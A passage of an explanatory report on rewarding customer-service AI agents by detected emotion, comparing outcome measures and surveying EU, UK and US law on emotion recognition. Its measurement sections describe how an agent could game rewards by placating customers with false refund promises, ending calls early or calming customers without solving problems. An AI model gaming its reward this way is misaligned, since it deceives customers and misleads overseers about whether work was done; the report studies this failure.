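Experts can consider what a database check omits, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, review took about 10.8 minutes per task. At that rate, 200 conversations would take 36 hours to review, and a million would take 180,000 hours. A company can use experts to test an agent or correct a cheaper measure, but it can hardly use them to reward every conversation.

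Reviewers need the company's records as well as the transcript. Jiang and colleagues describe a frustrated customer at Keeta who wanted a refund after a late courier led to a cancelled order. The company's system had returned no order number, so the agent correctly asked the customer to confirm the order instead of guessing. The conversation still looked like a failure because the agent never gave a refund status and displayed an order from the wrong restaurant or shop. In another case, the agent displayed the wrong order and never checked the right one, but the conversation seemed to progress because the customer confirmed the order displayed.

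The instructions for reviewers can also bring emotion back into the score. Under one rubric in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), the customer's experience counts as good if there is no sign of dissatisfaction at the end of the call, so an agent who placated the customer with a false promise would pass. The rubric's separate question about whether the agent avoided helping is more useful.

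Ng and colleagues have a language model score three kinds of fairness from 1 to 5: how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process, and whether the outcome was appropriate. This covers more than a database check, but they average the three scores. If that average were used as a reward, high scores for treatment and process could make up for a poor outcome. An agent that scores 5 for treatment, 5 for process and 2 for outcome gets 4.0, while one that scores 3, 3 and 5 gets 3.7.

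Language models are much cheaper than experts, but their verdicts can be unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one benchmark with a language model as judge 23 times, using the same agent and 95 tasks, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, though some of this variation came from the agent. The team's own benchmark uses a judge only for matters such as tone, and only after every factual check has passed, much like the conditional rewards discussed earlier. The judge agreed with the experts in 401 of 420 cases and was too strict in the other 19. The audit used different tasks, so the figures can't be compared directly.

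### Predicting a late outcome from early signals

A company that doesn't want to wait a month for the outcome can try to predict it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey et al., 2019) presents a method for combining several early measurements into one estimate of a later result. Athey and her colleagues applied it to a job training programme in California, where employment in the first year and a half could predict the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

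For a service agent, the company would use old conversations to estimate:

index = probability that the problem is solved after 30 days, given the early signals

The early signals could include a payment in the database, repeat contact within 48 hours and the customer's mood. Mood then counts only as much as it helped predict resolution in the past. The method gives the right average effect of switching to a new agent if the early signals capture every way the switch affects the final result, and if the relationship between signals and result is the same as in the old data.

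Training on the index can violate the second condition. Suppose the old agent solved 95% of problems when the database contained a payment. When it didn't, the agent solved 50% if the customer was calm and 20% if the customer was upset. The old agent recorded a payment in 60% of cases and left a quarter of the other customers calm, so the index averaged 68%. If a new agent learns to calm three-quarters of the customers without a recorded payment, but solves no more problems, the index still rises to 74%.

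The surrogate index is therefore better for comparing a few versions of an agent than as the reward. A company that did train on it would have to keep collecting 30-day outcomes and re-estimate the index after each round of training.

### One refund, ten measures

The refund call from earlier allows a direct comparison. Suppose the honest agent's new payment arrives after three weeks, as promised. The dishonest agent promised the money within five days but never sends it, and the customer starts a new chat on day 8. The mood scores are the same as before, the index uses the percentages above, and the ratings are invented.

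| Measure | Known on | Main cost | Honest bad news | False assurance | Easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final mood | Day 0 | A detector | +0.4 | +0.3 | Placate the customer |
| Rating after the call | Day 0 | A survey | 3 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 | Placate the customer |
| Length of the call | Day 0 | Almost none | 4 replies | 4 replies | End the call early |
| Silence counts as resolved | Day 0 | Almost none | Resolved | Resolved | Exhaust the customer |
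| Payment order in database | Day 0 | Building the check | Yes | No | Order a payment that will fail |
| Repeat contact in 48 hours | Day 2 | Linking contacts | None | None | Promise a later date |
| Surrogate index | Day 2 | Old outcome data | 95% | 50% | Calm the customer |
| Expert review with records | Within days | 11 minutes of work | Pass | Fail | Exploit gaps in the rubric |
| Rating after promised date | Day 22 or 6 | A later survey | 4 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 | Pay less than is due |
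| Repeat contact in 30 days | Day 30 | Linking contacts | None | Yes | Discourage the customer |

On the day of the call, only the payment order clearly distinguishes the two agents. The dishonest agent gets the higher immediate rating, and the difference in final mood is small enough for an ordinary detector error to reverse it. By day 30 the honest agent does better on several measures, but the company may already have retrained the agent many times. The company can store the conversations and add the late results to a later round of training.

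Even the payment order doesn't prove that the problem was resolved. This customer's original refund would have passed the same check, because the company ordered the payment before the bank rejected it. The company could give the agent a provisional reward for ordering the payment, then withdraw the reward if the bank doesn't confirm that the money arrived.

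## What does the law allow companies to do with customers' emotions?

Legislators didn't have emotion rewards in mind when they wrote the main laws on AI, personal data and recorded calls, so companies have to work out how the general rules apply. In the European Union, a company may detect a customer's emotions from their voice or face if it tells the customer, and stricter duties will follow in December 2027. Britain and the United States have no equivalent rules, and companies there mainly have to consider laws on data protection, biometrics and call recording.

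### Voices and faces, but not words

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data that software extracts from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. The text a person writes is not biometric data. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, gives sentiment analysis of a written article as an example of analysis that doesn't use biometric data.

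A chat agent rewarded for the sentiment of customers' typed messages therefore appears to fall outside the Act's rules on emotion recognition. The rules would apply if the reward also depended on how customers hit the keys. They also cover phone detectors that combine the caller's words with the sound of their voice, as Heusser and colleagues' detector did. It is less clear whether they cover a detector that receives only a transcript. Such a detector analyses words and not tone, which suggests that they don't, but the company had to process the caller's voice to obtain those words.

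A company can't avoid the rules by renaming the score. The Act's list of emotions includes satisfaction, and the Commission says that detecting an "angry attitude" also counts. Software that registers a raised voice counts as emotion recognition only if the company uses the raised voice to infer an emotion such as anger.

The definition also requires a real person. Meituan's agent learned from customers simulated by a language model. These customers have no biometric data, so this kind of training doesn't involve emotion recognition as the Act defines it.

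### Employees and customers

Since February 2025 the Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Commission, the ban stops a call centre from using webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but not from tracking anger or impatience in its customers' voices, for instance to help employees cope with those customers.

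The Commission says the rule is limited to work and education because of the imbalance of power there. An employee can hardly refuse an employer's monitoring, while a customer can in principle go elsewhere. This reasoning is less convincing for a customer waiting for a refund, because the company already has the money.

The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, as long as the results don't reach the human resources department or affect the employee's assessment or promotion. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) objects that the Act contains no such exception. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, so an employer that relies on the exception takes a risk.

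| What the software analyses | Customers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, face or typing rhythm | Allowed with notice, and high-risk rules from December 2027 | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Written words alone | Outside the emotion recognition rules | Outside the emotion recognition rules |

Data protection law applies to every cell of the table if the company can link the score to a person. The Act also bans deceptive techniques that lead people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, but only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. This ban applies whether or not the software uses biometric data. An agent that learned to falsely promise refunds could lead a customer to drop a valid claim. Losing one $80 refund probably wouldn't count as significant harm, so the EU's consumer law on misleading practices would more likely provide the remedy.

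### Two voices on one recording

The Act treats an employee's anger very differently from a customer's, and a detector that processes a whole recording may score both. A call between a customer and an AI agent contains only one human voice, but AI agents transfer some calls to staff, and companies' archives of calls handled by staff are an obvious source of training data.

The Commission discusses a similar problem with software that detects aggression in a football crowd but also captures the security staff. It considers this system outside the ban because its main aim is not to assess employees. The company using it must still take precautions against analysing employees and ensure that the system doesn't harm them. By analogy, a call centre could record the two sides of a call separately and run the detector only on the customer's side. If older recordings mix both voices, the call centre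 would first have to separate the speakers, and mistakes in that step would produce emotion scores for employees.

Even with perfect separation, a manager could rank staff by how angry their customers sound, without inferring any employee's emotions. The ban doesn't seem to cover this, though such a ranking could affect an employee's pay as much as a score for their own voice. According to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, a Hungarian bank that analysed emotion in customer calls used the results partly to rate the quality of its employees' work.

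### Notice now, stricter rules later

Since 2 August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2026), this duty applies whether the software runs during the conversation or afterwards, and companies must notify people no later than their first exposure. A spoken sentence at the start of a call could be enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026). For small firms, the lower of the two limits applies.

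This timing is awkward for a company that wants to compute rewards from last year's recordings, because it can't add a notice to calls that have already ended. It would be safest to contact those callers before running the detector, or to leave their calls out.

The notice that the AI Act requires doesn't have to explain why the company detects emotions. Under the Act, a company could therefore tell callers that software analyses their emotions without mentioning that it uses the results to train an agent. The Commission points out that data protection law does require companies to disclose such purposes.

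The duty also protects only people whose emotions the software analyses. If a company uses a detector during training and then switches it off, customers who later talk to the agent must normally be told that they are talking to an AI. But the emotion recognition rules don't require the company to tell them that it trained the agent to improve people's moods, even though these are the customers the agent may placate.

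The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) includes in this category call-centre software that estimates customers' satisfaction from the tone, pitch and volume of their voices. It mentions uses such as statistics, transferring angry callers to a person and improving customer care, but not training an agent. However, the classification depends on inferring emotion from biometric data, so a detector that supplies a training reward would very probably qualify. The Act exempts some low-impact systems, but not those that profile people, and scoring individual customers' emotions probably counts as profiling.

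Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document the system and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the EU postponed them in an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new date for emotion recognition as 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the amendment keeps a grace period for some existing systems. For now, a European company can run a voice-based emotion detector on customers without meeting the high-risk requirements, but it must tell them it is doing so.

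### Does "for training purposes" cover training an AI?

Many companies tell callers that they may record the call "for training purposes". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be specific, informed and given through a clear action. Callers will probably assume that new employees will listen to the recordings. The message doesn't mention emotion or AI, and staying on the line to ask about a refund is weak evidence of agreement to either. It is almost certainly not valid consent for training an agent on inferred emotions.

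Instead of consent, a company can rely on its legitimate interests if it needs the data for them and the customer's interests don't outweigh them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that this can be a legal basis for developing AI models. The test includes what people could reasonably expect, so a vague message hurts the company here too. The company must also show that it needs emotion scores, which is harder when payment records or repeat contacts would train the agent better.

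The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data only when a company uses it to identify someone. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, as the Commission acknowledges. A detector that scores a caller's anger without recognising who is speaking may therefore process biometric data under the AI Act but only ordinary personal data under the GDPR. The company would need a stronger justification if the detector revealed something about the caller's health, such as depression.

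The closest decided case concerns Budapest Bank. The EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how the bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords, estimated each customer's emotional state and ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees then chose whom to call back. The bank kept the results for 45 days, didn't tell customers about the analysis and gave them no way to object.

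Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank about €650,000 in February 2022 and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. The bank's own assessment had recognised a high risk to customers' rights, but the safeguards it described were not put into practice. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) lists the lack of a valid legal basis and the failure to balance the bank's interests against customers' rights among the reasons for the fine. The authority also criticised how poorly the software predicted emotions, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case*.

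The bank broke the law even though it used emotion scores for a fairly benign purpose, calling unhappy customers. But the decision doesn't establish that training on customers' emotions is always unlawful, because the bank had neglected basic duties. A company that explained the training clearly and let customers refuse would have a much better case.

The right to object is particularly hard to respect in training. A company can delete a customer's recordings after training, but the rewards computed from them have already changed the agent's weights, together with rewards from thousands of other calls. A company that takes objections seriously therefore has to collect them before training, when it can still leave those recordings out.

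### Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its data protection law closely resembles the GDPR. In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warned companies against relying on emotion analysis. It called the technology immature, said it had not yet seen any that met data protection requirements, and pointed to the risk of discrimination. Its examples included sentiment analysis as well as facial movements and heartbeats, so the warning was broader than the EU's biometric definition. The warning reflected the regulator's reading of existing law and did not ban anything.

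American law varies widely from state to state. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. The law doesn't define "voiceprint", but courts have generally taken it to mean something that can identify the speaker. A detector that only measures how agitated a voice sounds may therefore fall outside the law, but a system that also recognises returning callers by voice is probably covered. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal court in Illinois let a customer pursue a claim that an AI order-taker at a drive-through had collected voiceprints. Texas also requires notice and consent for voiceprints, but only its attorney general can enforce the law.

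Call-recording laws may matter more, because they don't depend on biometrics. Federal law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, and the company can be that participant. California requires everyone on a confidential call to agree, and lets people claim $5,000 for each violation. It also has a rule against outsiders listening in, which creates a problem for companies that buy their AI from a supplier.

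In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called companies such as Verizon and Hulu accused Google of eavesdropping through the call-centre AI it supplied. Google argued that it was only providing a tool. In February 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case because Google could count as an outsider if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. Later that year another federal judge in California allowed a similar claim against ConverseNow, whose AI takes telephone orders for restaurants. Both rulings only allowed the cases to continue, and other judges have instead asked whether the supplier actually used the data for itself. Under either approach, a supplier that trains its own agent on the moods of its clients' customers would be easier to sue than one that only processes calls for the client.

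California also requires a person's express written consent before anyone examines stress in their voice to determine whether they are telling the truth. Using emotion-detection software to reward agents for calming customers wouldn't break this rule, but using it to decide whether a complaint is honest could.

### Should customers know that their mood trains the system?

EU data protection law requires companies to disclose the purposes for which they use personal data, but a sentence deep in a privacy policy may meet this requirement without informing any customers. Outside the EU, and for people who only talk to the agent after it has been trained, the law often lets the company decide whether to tell them. Whether customers should actually know about the training is therefore partly an ethical question.

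The best argument for telling customers that an agent was trained on detected emotion is that they would interpret the conversation differently. A customer who knows that the agent learned to improve people's moods has a reason to ask for a reference number instead of relying on a reassuring promise. Unlike someone who answers a survey, a caller whose voice shakes may also have no idea that the company is using their reaction. If companies had to say publicly what they reward agents for, journalists and regulators could ask whether those agents solve problems.

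Opponents of disclosure can point to human employees, who learn from customers' reactions every day without announcing it. They can also argue that one call has almost no effect on the agent, and that callers already sit through too many recorded messages. Disclosure could also make the detected emotions less reliable, because customers who knew their emotions affected the agent's reward might exaggerate their anger, as people did in Andrade and Ho's bargaining experiment.

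The comparison with employees is weak, because an employee doesn't score every customer's voice or apply what they learned to a million conversations at once. The worry about exaggeration is more serious, but it is mainly a reason to keep the exact formula private. A company can tell callers that it uses their tone of voice to train its AI without revealing how it scores a furious opening. A short notice at the start of the call, with details available on request, would add little to the messages callers already hear.

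It is less clear whether customers should be able to refuse and still receive the same service. Allowing this respects people who don't want to contribute their data. But if dissatisfied customers refuse more often, the agent will learn mostly from satisfied ones and may become worse at helping people with the most serious problems. A company could reduce this bias by training on simulated complaints or verified outcomes, neither of which requires recording how the customer felt.
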